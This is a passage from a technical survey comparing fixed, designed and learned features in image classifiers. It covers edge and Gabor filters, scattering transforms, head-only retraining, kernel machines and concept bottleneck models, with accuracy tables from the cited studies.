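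The comparison on Flowers102 also depends on the blur that Linse and colleagues added before PFNet18's shortcuts discard pixels. Without the blur, PFNet18 does slightly worse than the standard ResNet-18. When both networks have the blur, ResNet-18 reaches 74.4% accuracy, 6.3 points below PFNet18. A designer who fixes the filters may have to redesign other parts of the network too.

### Whether fewer parameters explain the gains

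A network with millions of adjustable weights can easily overfit 2,000 images by learning accidental details of the training set. Any restriction on the network might therefore help, even with poorly chosen filters. Linse and colleagues tested this on Flowers102 by replacing the edge filters in PFNet18 with sixteen random ones. They also let training adjust the filters, starting from either the edge filters or the random ones.

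| Network (Flowers102, all with the blur) | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| PFNet18, edge filters, frozen | 80.7% ± 0.4 |
| PFNet18, edge filters, then trained | 80.1% ± 0.6 |
| PFNet18, random filters, frozen | 74.0% ± 1.2 |
| PFNet18, random filters, then trained | 74.5% ± 0.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 74.4% ± 0.6 |

PFNet18 has the same small number of trainable weights with random filters as with edge filters, but with random filters it is no more accurate than ResNet-18. The gain on this dataset therefore comes from the choice of filters, and having fewer parameters alone explains little or none of it.

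The trainable versions have only 2,448 additional weights, because each of the network's 17 fixed-filter layers gets its own sixteen filters. Training could in principle have turned the random filters into edge filters, but the filters it produced were not nearly as good. When training started from edge filters, there was little to improve. With only 2,040 training images, choosing useful filters in advance helped more than learning them.

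Linse and colleagues did not repeat this test on the other datasets, so fewer parameters may still explain the gain on Caltech101. They also did not train PFNet18 on ImageNet. The advantage of chosen filters probably shrinks as data become plentiful, because the network can then learn good filters from the data. PFNet18's lower accuracy on CIFAR-10 is consistent with this, as is the ConvNeXt experiment, in which frozen filters brought no gain with 1.28 million training images.

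### Random filters as a control

Good accuracy with chosen filters can also mean that the choice of filters hardly matters. On CIFAR-10, Gavrikov and Keuper's random frozen filters reduced accuracy only slightly in networks where 1×1 convolutions followed them. On ImageNet, the losses were larger. Six such networks lost between 3.2 and 8.2 points, while ResNet-18, which lacks these 1×1 convolutions, lost 35.3. The ImageNet figures come from single runs.

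Gavrikov and Keuper then varied the amount of mixing directly. They took ResNet-18d, a slightly modified ResNet-18, and replaced each spatial convolution with a larger set of random frozen filters followed by a learned 1×1 convolution. They put no non-linearity between them, so the pair is equivalent to one ordinary convolution. The multiple in the table is the number of frozen filters for each output channel.

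| ResNet-18d on ImageNet | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Frozen random filters, no added mixing | 37.9% |
| Added mixing, 1 filter per output channel | 61.3% |
| Added mixing, 8 filters per output channel | 71.3% |
| Added mixing, 64 filters per output channel | 72.5% |
| Added mixing, 128 filters per output channel | 72.3% |
| Ordinary network, all filters learned | 72.6% |

The number of dimensions the frozen filters span explains most of the rise in accuracy. In a layer with equal numbers of input and output channels, one frozen 3×3 filter per output channel covers at most a ninth of the dimensions of the space of possible filters. Eight per channel cover at most eight ninths, and nine or more can be combined to produce every possible filter. Freezing 64 or 128 filters per channel therefore no longer restricts the layer, and accuracy returns to normal, as expected. The same happened on smaller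 tasks. A 20-layer network with 128 random filters per output channel reached 91.9% on CIFAR-10 and 61.3% on CIFAR-100, compared with 91.6% and 60.8% for the ordinary version. These differences are close to the variation between runs.

Near-normal accuracy is thus weak evidence that a designer chose well, unless the experiment also tests random filters. Linse and colleagues made this comparison, but Lindeberg and colleagues did not report one for ConvNeXt. The closest substitute is the pair of MobileNets in Gavrikov and Keuper's ImageNet experiments, which, like ConvNeXt, apply one spatial filter to each channel and mix the channels afterwards. They were among the six networks that lost between 3.2 and 8.2 points with random filters, whereas ConvNeXt lost 0.25 points or less with its eight chosen filters. This suggests that good filters raise ImageNet accuracy by several points over random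 ones, but the networks differ in too many other ways for a firm estimate.

ConvNeXt's large filters are another reason to expect the choice of fixed filters to affect its accuracy. Gavrikov and Keuper found that random filters reduced accuracy more as filter size increased from 3×3 to 5×5, 7×7 and 9×9. Large trained filters vary mostly near the centre and stay almost constant towards the border. Random filters vary equally everywhere, and so do weighted sums of them, unless the network has a great many to combine. Unlike random filters, the eight idealised filters are concentrated near the centre, with fitted widths σ all below about 1.1 pixels on a grid seven pixels wide.

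### What the mixing weights learn

Even when a designer fixes all the filters, what the deeper channels detect remains unknown. Linse and colleagues studied this in PFNet18 using feature visualisation, which starts from a noise image and adjusts its pixels until a chosen channel or output responds as strongly as possible. In the network trained on Caltech101, early channels responded to simple repeating textures, while later ones responded to more detailed shapes and eventually to whole objects. The image for the "cougar face" output had a head with two eyes and ears, and the one for "motorbike" had two wheels and a saddle. These examples show that the network can learn such clear features, but Linse and colleagues picked them by hand, so they don't show how typical these features are.

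Training built PFNet18's detectors for cougar ears and motorbike wheels from the outputs of sixteen fixed edge filters, by learning how much weight to give each output at every layer. This is how the network can perform well with such simple filters. It is also the main objection to treating the result as proof that designers can choose a network's features, because the designer chose only the filters, and the features that reach the head were learned.

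Guth and Ménard's experiments with random labels support the objection. Their frozen filters were the same for networks trained on true labels and networks trained on random ones, but the mixing weights were very different. The two sets of mixing weights scored about 0.2 for similarity, on a scale where 0 means no more similarity than chance and 1 is the most that sampling noise allows. Because the filters do not depend on the task, they are easy to choose in advance, but they also carry little information about what the network has learned to do.

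One response is to fix some of the mixing weights as well. Guth and Ménard compared networks trained on different sets of natural images and found that their mixing patterns were similar in the early layers and less so in deeper ones. They suggest that, in principle, a network could have these early patterns built in, and training would set only the deeper, task-specific layers. But they did not try to interpret the patterns individually, so a designer who used them would be copying weights from a trained network without knowing what they meant. This would save training but would not help anyone write down a requirement.

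Fixed filters also provide numerical guarantees, even where their inputs have no known meaning. In PFNet18 the absolute values of each filter's weights sum to 1, so if no value in a channel changes by more than δ, the filter's response cannot change by more than δ, at any depth. The mixing weights have no such limit and can magnify the change at the next step, so the guarantee covers only the filtering step of each layer unless the designer also constrains the mixing weights.

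### Fixed Gabor filters and the loss of mixing

Fixed filters in convolutional networks predate all of these experiments, and designers usually put them in the first layer. Sarwar, Panda and Roy (2017), in *Gabor Filter Assisted Energy Efficient Fast Learning Convolutional Neural Networks*, extended the idea to later layers to save energy, since a computer does not have to calculate updates for weights that never change.

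The first experiment used a small network for MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The network had six 5×5 filters in its first convolutional layer, twelve output maps in its second, and one dense layer. With all weights learned, it reached 99.09% accuracy. Replacing the six first-layer filters with Gabor filters at 30-degree intervals lowered accuracy by 0.62 percentage points, which raised the number of errors per 10,000 digits from about 91 to 153. It also reduced the estimated training energy by 21%.

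Sarwar and colleagues also fixed two-thirds of the spatial filters in each convolutional layer of a deeper network for CIFAR-10. Accuracy fell 3.34 points from a baseline of 88.5%. They then let the Gabor filters in the last two of the network's three blocks train for the first 30% of training before freezing them, which reduced the drop to 1.95 points. Because those filters were partly learned, a designer would not know their exact weights before training.

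The most informative result for head-only retraining comes from the MNIST network with Gabor filters in both layers. Its accuracy was about 93.2%, 5.85 points lower than the fully learned network's, and it made roughly seven times as many errors. When Sarwar and colleagues fixed only half of the second layer's filters, the loss was 1.14 points.

The way the fully fixed network combines its channels can explain much of this difference. The second layer applies twelve Gabor filters, using each one on all six maps from the first layer and adding the six results. Convolution is linear, so adding the results is the same as adding the six maps first and filtering the sum:

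g ∗ X₁ + … + g ∗ X₆ = g ∗ (X₁ + … + X₆).

The first layer separates edges by orientation, but this sum combines them again. The fixed second layer gives all six orientations the same weights, whereas a learned one can give each its own. After the second pooling, the dense layer classifies the digit from twelve 4×4 maps, or 192 numbers. It is the only layer whose connection weights training can still adjust.

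## Accuracy when only the classifier is trained

When a designer fixes every convolutional weight, as Sarwar and colleagues did in an MNIST network with Gabor filters in both convolutional layers, training can adjust only the classifier. Accuracy may fall because a new classifier on frozen features performs worse than a jointly trained network, or because the chosen features are worse than learned ones. In experiments that freeze learned features and train a new classifier on them, only the first cause applies, and the loss in accuracy is very small.

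### A new head on learned features

In *Repair of Convolutional Neural Networks using Convex Optimization*, Guidotti and Leofante (2019) trained one convolutional network on MNIST and another on CIFAR-10. They then froze the convolutional layers and replaced the dense layers with a linear support vector machine (SVM). A linear SVM computes its scores the same way a single dense layer does, but it is trained to place each boundary between classes as far as possible from the nearest training examples. They also tried an SVM with a Gaussian kernel, which allows curved boundaries.

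| Head on the same frozen features | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Original dense layers | 97.12% | 85.40% |
| Linear SVM | 98.72% | 85.60% |
| SVM with a Gaussian kernel | 98.86% | 85.51% |

The CIFAR-10 differences are smaller than the sampling error of a 10,000-image test set, about 0.35 points. The MNIST gain may only mean that the original network was poorly trained, since Sarwar and colleagues' small learned network reached 99.09%.

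The linear heads are far smaller than the dense layers they replaced. On CIFAR-10, the dense layers had about 4.7 million weights and 1,536 ReLUs, while the linear SVM has 40,960 weights and no ReLUs. A verifier therefore has less to compute in the head, but it must still handle all the ReLUs in the convolutional layers.

Training had already adapted these features to the same ten classes, an advantage that chosen features lack. Hertel, Barth and colleagues (2017) removed that advantage in *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks as Generic Feature Extractors* by taking the features from a different task. They trained a network with five convolutional and three dense layers on ImageNet, then retrained only the dense layers on three other datasets. For comparison, they also trained the whole network on each dataset.

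| Dataset | Only the head retrained | Whole network trained |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.54% | 99.68% |
| CIFAR-10 | 89.14% | 89.99% |
| CIFAR-100 | 67.68% | 63.65% |

Features learned from photographs worked almost as well on handwritten digits as features learned from digits. On CIFAR-100, which has only 500 training images per class, features learned from other data gave accuracy four points higher than features learned from CIFAR-100 itself. Retraining only the head was also quicker, and on CIFAR-100 it reached an accuracy in one pass through the data that full training took about ten passes to reach.

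Freezing good features and retraining the head lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point in all these experiments. If a network with chosen features loses much more accuracy than that, the likely cause is the features themselves or a head too simple to use them.

### Repairing a linear head

Guidotti and Leofante replaced the dense layers to make it easier to repair the network, meaning to adjust its weights to correct known errors. They looked for errors with the fast gradient sign method, an attack that changes each pixel's value by a small amount ε in whichever direction increases the network's error. Larger values of ε lowered the accuracy of every network. The networks with linear SVMs kept their accuracy on ordinary images but generally seemed more vulnerable to the attack than the originals.

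The repair starts from one adversarial image, whose features are x₁, …, x_d. Let w_ij be the weight of feature j in the score for class i, and let y_i be the score that class i should have. The method looks for weight changes γ_ij that minimise

Σ |γ_ij| + Σ δ_i

subject to

y_i − δ_i ≤ Σⱼ (w_ij + γ_ij) · x_j ≤ y_i + δ_i, with δ_i ≥ 0, for every class i.

The term δ_i allows some error in the score for class i but penalizes it. The features are fixed numbers, so each score is a linear function of the unknown changes, and a standard solver can find the best solution. If the repair also had to change a hidden layer, unknown changes in one layer would multiply unknown changes in the next, and the problem would no longer be convex. Edge filters would give the same advantage, since it comes from combining frozen features with a linear head.

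On CIFAR-10, even this simple problem had 40,960 unknowns, too many for the solver. So Guidotti and Leofante used a statistical test to find the features that the attack shifted noticeably, and changed only the weights on those features, which left fewer than 6,000 unknowns.

On MNIST, a repair based on a single adversarial image also corrected at least a fifth of the other adversarial images, but on CIFAR-10 the improvement was slight. New attacks on the repaired networks still succeeded, and the repaired networks were less robust than the originals. This is unsurprising, because the constraints apply to one image, whereas local robustness concerns every image in a region. Because of the allowance δ_i, the method does not guarantee the right answer even for the image it repairs.

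### How the scattering transform works

The scattering transform has been the main source of chosen features in experiments that train only the classifier. Its filters are wavelets, which resemble Gabor filters but always have weights that sum to zero. The transform uses copies of one wavelet in several sizes and usually eight orientations. Each copy is a pair of filters, one symmetric and one antisymmetric, so it responds to both lines and edges.

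If the two filters give responses a and b at some position, the transform combines them into the modulus, √(a² + b²). A small shift in a stripe's position changes a and b but has little effect on the modulus, which measures the pattern's strength. The transform then averages the modulus over a window 2^J pixels wide and keeps about one value per window. Averaging the wavelet responses directly would leave almost nothing, because their positive and negative values cancel out.

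Averaging discards the way a pattern's strength varies within the window. Two patches may contain the same total amount of fine vertical texture, spread evenly in one and gathered into bands in the other. To tell them apart, the transform applies larger wavelets to the modulus map before averaging. Let ψ_{j,θ} be the wavelet of size 2^j and orientation θ, and let φ_J be the averaging filter. The features are then

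S₀x = x ∗ φ_J,

S₁x = |x ∗ ψ_{j,θ}| ∗ φ_J,

S₂x = ||x ∗ ψ_{j,θ}| ∗ ψ_{k,η}| ∗ φ_J, with k > j.

A third round is possible, but Oyallon and colleagues leave it out because it would contain negligible energy.

For CIFAR-10, they use two sizes and eight orientations. Each colour channel then has one S₀ feature, 2 × 8 = 16 S₁ features and 8 × 8 = 64 S₂ features at every position, or 81 in total. Three colours on an 8×8 grid give 15,552 numbers, about five times the image's 3,072 pixel values.

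### Why it does not amplify small changes

Oyallon and Mallat (2014), in *Deep Roto-Translation Scattering for Object Classification*, argued that this design makes features stable. Let ‖v‖ be the length of a list of numbers v, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. For any two images x and x′, the scattering features satisfy

‖Sx − Sx′‖ ≤ ‖x − x′‖.

The transform's Lipschitz constant, an upper bound on how much its output can change per unit of change in its input, is therefore at most 1. This follows because no step can increase the distance between two images:

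- With suitable scaling, the wavelets and the averaging filter divide up the image's energy without adding to it, so ‖x ∗ φ‖² + Σ ‖x ∗ ψ‖² ≤ ‖x‖². Filtering is linear, so the same holds for the difference x − x′.
- The modulus cannot increase distances, because ||a| − |b|| ≤ |a − b| for any two numbers, including complex ones.
- The final averaging cannot increase distances either.

A chain of such steps has the same property. A learned layer, such as PFNet18's mixing weights, has no such limit unless its designer imposes one. Oyallon and Mallat also cite a proof that a small deformation of the image, such as a slight stretch, changes the features only in proportion to its size.

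They concluded that scattering networks avoid the instability that researchers had found in AlexNet, an influential learned network from 2012. This holds for the features but not for a classifier that uses them. If the head is linear, with weights w_c and w_k for classes c and k, changing the input from x to x′ can change the gap between the two scores by up to ‖w_c − w_k‖ · ‖x − x′‖, and the weights may be large. Oyallon and colleagues later attacked a linear head on scattering features and found a small change to an image of a tiger cat that switched its label from the correct class to magnetic compass. They concluded that a Lipschitz constant of 1 is not enough for robustness when only a linear classifier follows.

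Many classifiers also rescale the features before classifying them, which can break the transform's stability bound. In *Differentially Private Learning Needs Better Features (or Much More Data)*, Tramèr and Boneh (2020) found that normalising each channel by its mean and variance raised CIFAR-10 accuracy from 58.0% to 70.7% after 20 passes through the data. But dividing a feature by a standard deviation of 0.01 multiplies every change in it by 100. Oyallon and Mallat take the logarithm of each feature, which greatly magnifies differences between values near zero. A proof that uses the transform's stability has to include these steps.

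### Scattering features with different heads

The accuracy of scattering features on CIFAR-10 depends heavily on the classifier trained on them. Tramèr and Boneh trained a single linear layer, Oyallon and Mallat trained an SVM with a Gaussian kernel, and Oyallon and colleagues trained both a dense classifier and a convolutional one.

| What training sets on top of scattering features | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
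|---|---|
| One linear layer | 71.1% |
| SVM with a Gaussian kernel | 82.3% |
| Dense layers, with three hidden layers of about 11,000 units | 84.7% |
| Convolutional layers (a modified wide ResNet) | 93.1% |
| *For comparison:* a 16-layer wide ResNet with nothing fixed | 95.7% |

The linear layer and the dense layers used the same 15,552 features, so most of the dense layers' 13.6-point advantage probably comes from the larger head, though the training procedures also differed. The dense layers have roughly 413 million weights and 33,000 ReLUs, while the linear layer has about 155,000 weights and no ReLUs. Using a larger head to make up for simple features therefore increases the work of verification.

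Oyallon and Mallat's figure of 82.3% also depended on an improved transform, which applies wavelets across neighbouring orientations as well as across space. Their classifier used the class labels to select about 2,000 features, so training partly determined which features were used. They reached 72.6% with S₀ and S₁ features alone and 80.3% after adding S₂, so the second round of wavelets contributed much more than the later refinements.

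The best learned network in their comparison reached 91.8% on CIFAR-10, and Oyallon and colleagues later listed a Highway network, another learned network of that period, at 92.4%. The learned networks' lead varied widely between datasets. It was 8.6 points on CIFAR-100 (65.4% against 56.8%) and 27 points (70.6% against 43.6%) on Caltech-256, a collection of photographs in 256 classes. The learned network for Caltech-256 had the advantage of training on ImageNet first.

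Other wavelet designs did no better. *Dual-Tree Wavelet Scattering Network with Parametric Log Transformation for Object Classification* (2017) reports 82.4% on CIFAR-10 with an SVM. *Deep Haar Scattering Networks* (2015), whose wavelets only add and subtract pairs of values, reports 78.7%. But the choice of features did matter. Oyallon and Mallat cite 53.2% for a network with random filters on greyscale CIFAR-10 and estimate that colour adds at most about 10 points, so random filters would still score well below scattering. These results are old, but they suggest that better wavelets alone would not have closed the gap.

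### How much trained convolutions recover

*Scaling the Scattering Transform* (Oyallon, Belilovsky and Zagoruyko, 2017) was the first to report ImageNet results for scattering followed by 1×1 convolutions and by a ResNet. Accuracy with 1×1 convolutions was 57.0%, almost the same as AlexNet's 56.9%, although the scattering network has six learned layers and AlexNet has eight.

Training this network resembles dense-only retraining, because a 1×1 convolution is a dense layer applied separately at each position. The three 1×1 convolutions process every 16×16-pixel region with the same weights, and ordinary dense layers then combine the results from the 196 regions. Training therefore sets the weights of dense layers only, although the shared ones extract further features. Weight sharing probably explains much of the improvement over the 42.0% accuracy of an ordinary dense head, because the shared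 layers learn from 196 regions in every image.

The inputs to the first shared layer have known orientations, so Oyallon and colleagues could examine how the layer's weights depend on orientation. They found that the weights vary smoothly from one orientation to the next, which makes the layer's outputs less sensitive to small rotations. They then expressed the weights as sums of waves across orientation and set the smallest 80% of the coefficients to zero. Accuracy fell by only about two points, even without retraining. This analysis would be much harder with learned features, which have no natural order.

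The shared layers, which were trained on ImageNet, also improved the features for other tasks. On Caltech-101, a linear SVM reached 62.8% accuracy with the scattering features alone, and 76.5%, 80.1% and 82.9% with the outputs of the first, second and third shared layers.

On ImageNet, a dense head on scattering features is 26.9 points less accurate than ResNet-18. The shared layers recover 15.0 of those points, and a trained ten-layer ResNet, which also learns spatial patterns, recovers 26.7. On CIFAR-10, the dense head is 11.0 points less accurate than the fully learned wide ResNet, and trained convolutions recover 8.4 of those points. The ten-layer ResNet has 12.8 million parameters, slightly more than ResNet-18's 11.7 million, so fixing the early layers reduced the number of trained layers but not the number of trained weights.

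Oyallon and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment on CIFAR-10. They took a scattering network that reached 91.4% accuracy, froze its trained convolutional layers, and replaced the scattering transform with five learned layers. After training, the new network was about one point less accurate, so learned early layers were no better than scattering when the later layers had already adapted to scattering features.

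With little training data, a network that uses a scattering transform can be more accurate than one that learns all its layers. The figures below come from networks trained on small subsets of CIFAR-10, with trained convolutions after the transform.

| Training images | Scattering, then a wide ResNet | Wide ResNet alone |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 38.9% | 34.7% |
| 500 | 54.7% | 46.5% |
| 1,000 | 62.0% | 60.0% |
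| 50,000 | 93.1% | 95.7% |

In *Efficient Hybrid Network*, Minskiy and Bober (2022) write that the main weakness of networks that replace early layers with scattering is their disadvantage when training data is plentiful. They instead keep the learned layers and add scattering features alongside them at two points in the network. Trained from scratch on four image-classification tasks, the combined network's mean average precision was on average 3.4 points higher than that of the same network without scattering. Removing the scattering features from the combined network lowered the score by 5.1 points on average. Scattering features therefore contain useful information, but the head in this design receives a learned mixture of them and ordinary learned features, so its inputs have no designed meaning.

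Matching ResNet-18 was a stronger result in 2017 than it would be now. Oyallon and colleagues list a 200-layer ResNet at 78.3% on ImageNet. The fully learned ConvNeXt V2 Tiny reaches 82.8%, about twice the accuracy of a dense head on scattering features.

### Chosen and learned features with the same head

Training the same simple classifier on each set of features allows a direct comparison. Tramèr and Boneh trained linear classifiers on CIFAR-10 and reached 71.1% accuracy with scattering features, 84% with features from a network trained on CIFAR-100, and 95% with features from a network trained on unlabelled ImageNet images. The ImageNet features were 24 points better than the scattering features, even though the network that produced them was not trained on CIFAR-10. On easier tasks, scattering features left little room for improvement. A linear classifier on them reached 99.3% on MNIST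 and 91.5% on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothes.

The same ordering appears on ImageNet. Oyallon and colleagues obtained 17.4% accuracy with a linear head on scattering features, compared with 12.9% for a random network and between 22.3% and 34.7% for several networks trained without labels. Such results depend heavily on the details of the set-up. Zarka and colleagues obtained 26.1% with a linear head on scattering features, which is still lower than most of the results for learned features.

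*Generic Deep Networks with Wavelet Scattering* (Oyallon, Mallat and Sifre, 2014) gives a likely reason for the difference. It compares scattering with the successive layers of a network trained on ImageNet, classifying with a linear SVM each time. On Caltech-101, two rounds of scattering gave 68.8% accuracy, slightly more than the 66.2% from the learned network's first two layers. A third round of wavelets did not improve scattering, but the learned network reached 72.3% with three layers and 85.5% with seven. Wavelets can replace the early layers because those layers mostly describe local geometry, but nobody has an equally good formula for what the later layers compute.

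Chosen features have a clear advantage when something makes learning difficult. Tramèr and Boneh studied differential privacy, a guarantee that a trained model reveals little about any single training example. If A is the training procedure, and D and D′ are datasets that differ in one record, then for any set S of possible models

Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Smaller values of ε and δ give more privacy. The usual training method limits the influence of each example and adds random noise to every update.

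Under differential privacy with ε = 3 on CIFAR-10, a linear head on scattering features reached 67.0% accuracy, while the best fully learned network in Tramèr and Boneh's own search reached 59.2%. On MNIST, the scattering model was more accurate despite having more weights than the learned network, so its advantage does not come from having fewer weights. Tramèr and Boneh argue that noise forces training to take small steps, and that a linear head on good features learns quickly despite them. They found that a fully learned network needed about ten times as much private data to overtake scattering.

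Learned features also outperformed designed ones under differential privacy when they came from public images, reaching 92.7% accuracy with ε = 2. *Self-Supervised Pretraining for Differentially Private Learning* (2022) likewise reports that features learned without labels are more effective than scattering features. A private classifier benefits from having good features before training begins, whether they are learned or designed.

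### Fixed kernels and kernels that learn

Kernel machines offer another comparison between fixed and learned features. A kernel machine classifies an image by calculating its similarity to every training image and taking a weighted sum of the similarities. The similarity formula is fixed in advance, and training sets only the weights. This is equivalent to training a linear head on a fixed, possibly infinite set of features.

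Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanism of feature learning in convolutional neural networks*, started with a kernel that compares images patch by patch, as a very wide convolutional network with unchanging features would. They then let it learn features by the following steps:

1. Train the kernel machine, giving a predictor f.
2. For each patch p of each training image, compute the gradient ∇f, which measures how strongly each pixel in the patch affects the prediction.
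3. Average the products of these gradients to obtain a matrix M = average of ∇f · ∇fᵀ.
4. Replace the product pᵀq of two patches in the similarity formula with pᵀMq, and repeat.

Patterns that strongly affect the prediction now get more weight when the kernel compares two patches. Beaglehole and colleagues call this method a convolutional recursive feature machine. A deep version repeats it layer by layer.

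| Dataset | Fixed kernel | Learned features | Deep version | Three-layer learned network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 81.38% | 85.02% | 87.28% | 84.48% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 91.76% | 93.02% | 93.02% | 93.35% |
| EMNIST (handwritten characters) | 86.01% | 86.73% | 87.60% | 88.35% |
| CIFAR-10 | 67.74% | 67.97% | 67.97% | 64.90% |
| CIFAR-100 | 37.64% | 37.64% | 37.64% | 29.78% |

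Learning features clearly helped on house numbers, but it made almost no difference on CIFAR-10 and none on CIFAR-100. On both CIFAR datasets, the fixed kernel was also more accurate than the small learned network. Memory limits restricted the experiments with the deep version, and all these networks fall far short of the best results on CIFAR-10, so the table shows little about what learned features add in a large network.

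Learning features had the greatest advantage when Beaglehole and colleagues placed MNIST digits at random positions on larger images filled with random values. As this noise increased, the fixed kernel fell far behind both the learned network and the feature-learning kernels, which could amplify the digit and suppress the background.

The patterns that M amplified most on house numbers looked like edge detectors. Hand-chosen edge filters might have produced some of the gain without any learned features, but Beaglehole and colleagues did not test a kernel that used them.

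## Accuracy when the features are named concepts

A named concept such as "has wings" needs a learned detector, because nobody has a formula for it. The accuracy of a network built on such concepts depends on whether they are enough to determine the label, and on whether the detectors' scores carry information beyond the named concepts.

### Training a concept bottleneck

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived an older design in which a network g turns an image x into k concept scores, and a head f turns those scores alone into a label. Each training image xᵢ needs a label yᵢ and k concept annotations cᵢⱼ. Sequential training starts with the detectors and chooses g to minimise

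Σᵢ Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(xᵢ), cᵢⱼ),

where L_C measures the error in one concept. It then freezes g and chooses f to minimise

Σᵢ L_Y(f(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ),

where L_Y measures the error in the label. This second step is dense-only retraining, with learned detectors in place of fixed filters. Independent training is the same except that the head learns from the true annotations instead of the detectors' scores. Joint training sets f and g together by minimising

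Σᵢ [ L_Y(f(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ) + λ Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(xᵢ), cᵢⱼ) ].

With a small λ, training can distort the concept scores whenever this improves the label.

Koh and colleagues tried all three on two tasks. The first was to identify 200 bird species in the CUB photographs from 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape. The second was to grade arthritis in knee X-rays from ten clinical signs, such as bone spurs. The knee figures are root-mean-square errors, so lower is better.

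| Training | Bird accuracy | Knee grading error |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 76.0% | 0.435 |
| Sequential | 75.7% | 0.418 |
| Joint | 80.1% | 0.418 |
| Standard network without concepts | 82.5% | 0.441 |

Using the concepts does not reduce accuracy on the knee X-rays, probably because radiologists use the same signs to assign the grade. On birds, sequential training lowers accuracy by 6.8 percentage points, and joint training recovers 4.4 of them. More accurate concepts explain little of the recovery, since the average concept error is 3.4% with sequential training and 3.1% with joint training. At an error of 3.4%, about four of the 112 attributes are wrong in a typical photograph.

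The bird annotations also make the task easier than it sounds. The original annotations were noisy, so Koh and colleagues replaced them with the majority answer for each species. If most crows in the data have black wings, every crow is labelled as having them, even if its wings are out of view. The 112 attributes therefore work as a code for the species, and a detector can do well by recognising the species and reporting its typical attributes.

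### Adding concepts to a trained network

Few datasets have concept annotations for every image. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, avoided the need for them by starting from a network that someone had already trained. They took its last layer of activations, a list of numbers a, and looked for a direction in that space for each concept. For "stripes", they collected 50 images with stripes and 50 without, from any source, and trained a linear SVM to separate the two groups' activations. The vector v perpendicular to the SVM's boundary represents the concept, and an image's score is

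⟨a, v⟩ / ‖v‖².

A linear head then learns to predict the labels from these scores, while everything before it stays fixed. Training adds a penalty on the head's weights, α‖w‖₁ + (1 − α)‖w‖₂², and the first term pushes many of the weights to exactly zero.

When the concepts are insufficient, a hybrid version applies a second linear head r to the original activations a and adds the result, r(a), to the concept head's score. In the table, AUC is the probability that the network ranks a random malignant skin lesion above a random benign one.

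| Dataset | Original network | Concepts only | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, accuracy | 88.8% | 77.7% | 87.1% |
| CIFAR-100, accuracy | 70.1% | 52.0% | 68.0% |
| CUB, accuracy | 61.2% | 58.8% | 61.0% |
| COCO-Stuff (everyday scenes), mean average precision | 77.0% | 74.1% | 76.8% |
| HAM10000 (skin lesions), AUC | 0.963 | 0.947 | 0.962 |
| ISIC (skin lesions), AUC | 0.821 | 0.736 | 0.801 |

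Yuksekgonul and colleagues nearly matched the original network's accuracy on HAM10000 using eight dermatological concepts. On ISIC, the score fell from 0.821 to 0.736, far more than the variation between their runs, though they describe this result as a match too. Accuracy fell most on CIFAR-100, by 18 points, where they used 170 general concepts such as "dog", "snow" and "blurriness".

The hybrid recovers most of the lost accuracy through a second head that bypasses the concepts. Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that this head mainly corrected mistakes and left confident predictions unchanged, but they acknowledge that it may dominate when the concepts are poor. Nothing limits its contribution, so the concept scores alone no longer determine the decision.

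They also took concepts from CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, which can produce a direction directly from a word such as "stripes". Accuracy with concepts alone rose to 83.3% on CIFAR-10 and 60.0% on CIFAR-100. But the CIFAR-100 network now had 527 concepts instead of 170, and adding concepts can raise accuracy whatever they mean.

### Random concepts as a control

In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) replaced the concept directions with random ones. On CIFAR-100, accuracy rose towards that of the original network as they added random directions. Several published methods that use meaningful concepts were only marginally more accurate than models using the same number of random directions.

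The explanation resembles the one for random filters followed by mixing weights. Suppose the activations lie in an m-dimensional subspace, so that a = Uz for a fixed matrix U and m free numbers z. Multiplying by a matrix P of K random directions gives the scores

s = Pa = (PU)z.

If K is at least m, PU almost certainly has full rank, so the head can recover z, and therefore a, by solving linear equations, and then apply the original network's final layer. Real activations fit this description only approximately, but Schmalwasser and colleagues cite evidence that these activations have far fewer effective dimensions than coordinates, so a moderate number of random directions can preserve most of the information.

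High accuracy after retraining the head is therefore no evidence that the concepts mean anything.

More recent methods close much of the accuracy gap by taking the concepts from the trained network. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) extracts directions from the network's activations, uses a multimodal language model to describe and score them, and selects some for the bottleneck. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rewrite activations as combinations of a few directions from a large set, called a dictionary. *AnyBottle* (2026) selects its concepts from such a dictionary. It reports matching or exceeding the original network's accuracy on six datasets. On five of them, it used 16 to 60 times fewer concepts than a linear head trained on the whole dictionary.

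A designer who needs "centre line present" cannot count on finding it in such a dictionary, because the network determines which concepts are available. Methods that start from a list of names have done less well. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, observes that models with automatically labelled concepts still tend to be less accurate than unconstrained networks, according to their developers' own figures.

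### How concept scores leak

Yes-or-no answers to "has wings" and "has jet engines" cannot separate two models of jet airliner, but most concept bottlenecks pass graded scores to the head. One airliner might get 0.93 for "has wings" and the other 0.97, and the head can learn to use that difference to tell them apart. Researchers call this leakage, because the score carries information about the label that the concept does not contain.

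Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that concept detectors' scores can carry information about the task that the true concept values do not. Their task was to decide whether an MNIST digit is odd or even, and their two concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so the correct answer to both concepts was always no. A head given the true concept values could only guess, with 50% accuracy, while a head trained on the detectors' scores reached 69%.

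The detectors were trained without the odd-or-even labels, so joint training was not the cause. A detector's score depends on how far an image lies from the detector's decision boundary, so it varies among images that all lack the concept. Mahinpei and colleagues found that the score for "is a 4" had a correlation of −0.72 with an image's position along the direction in which the images vary most. That position alone predicts odd or even with 86% accuracy.

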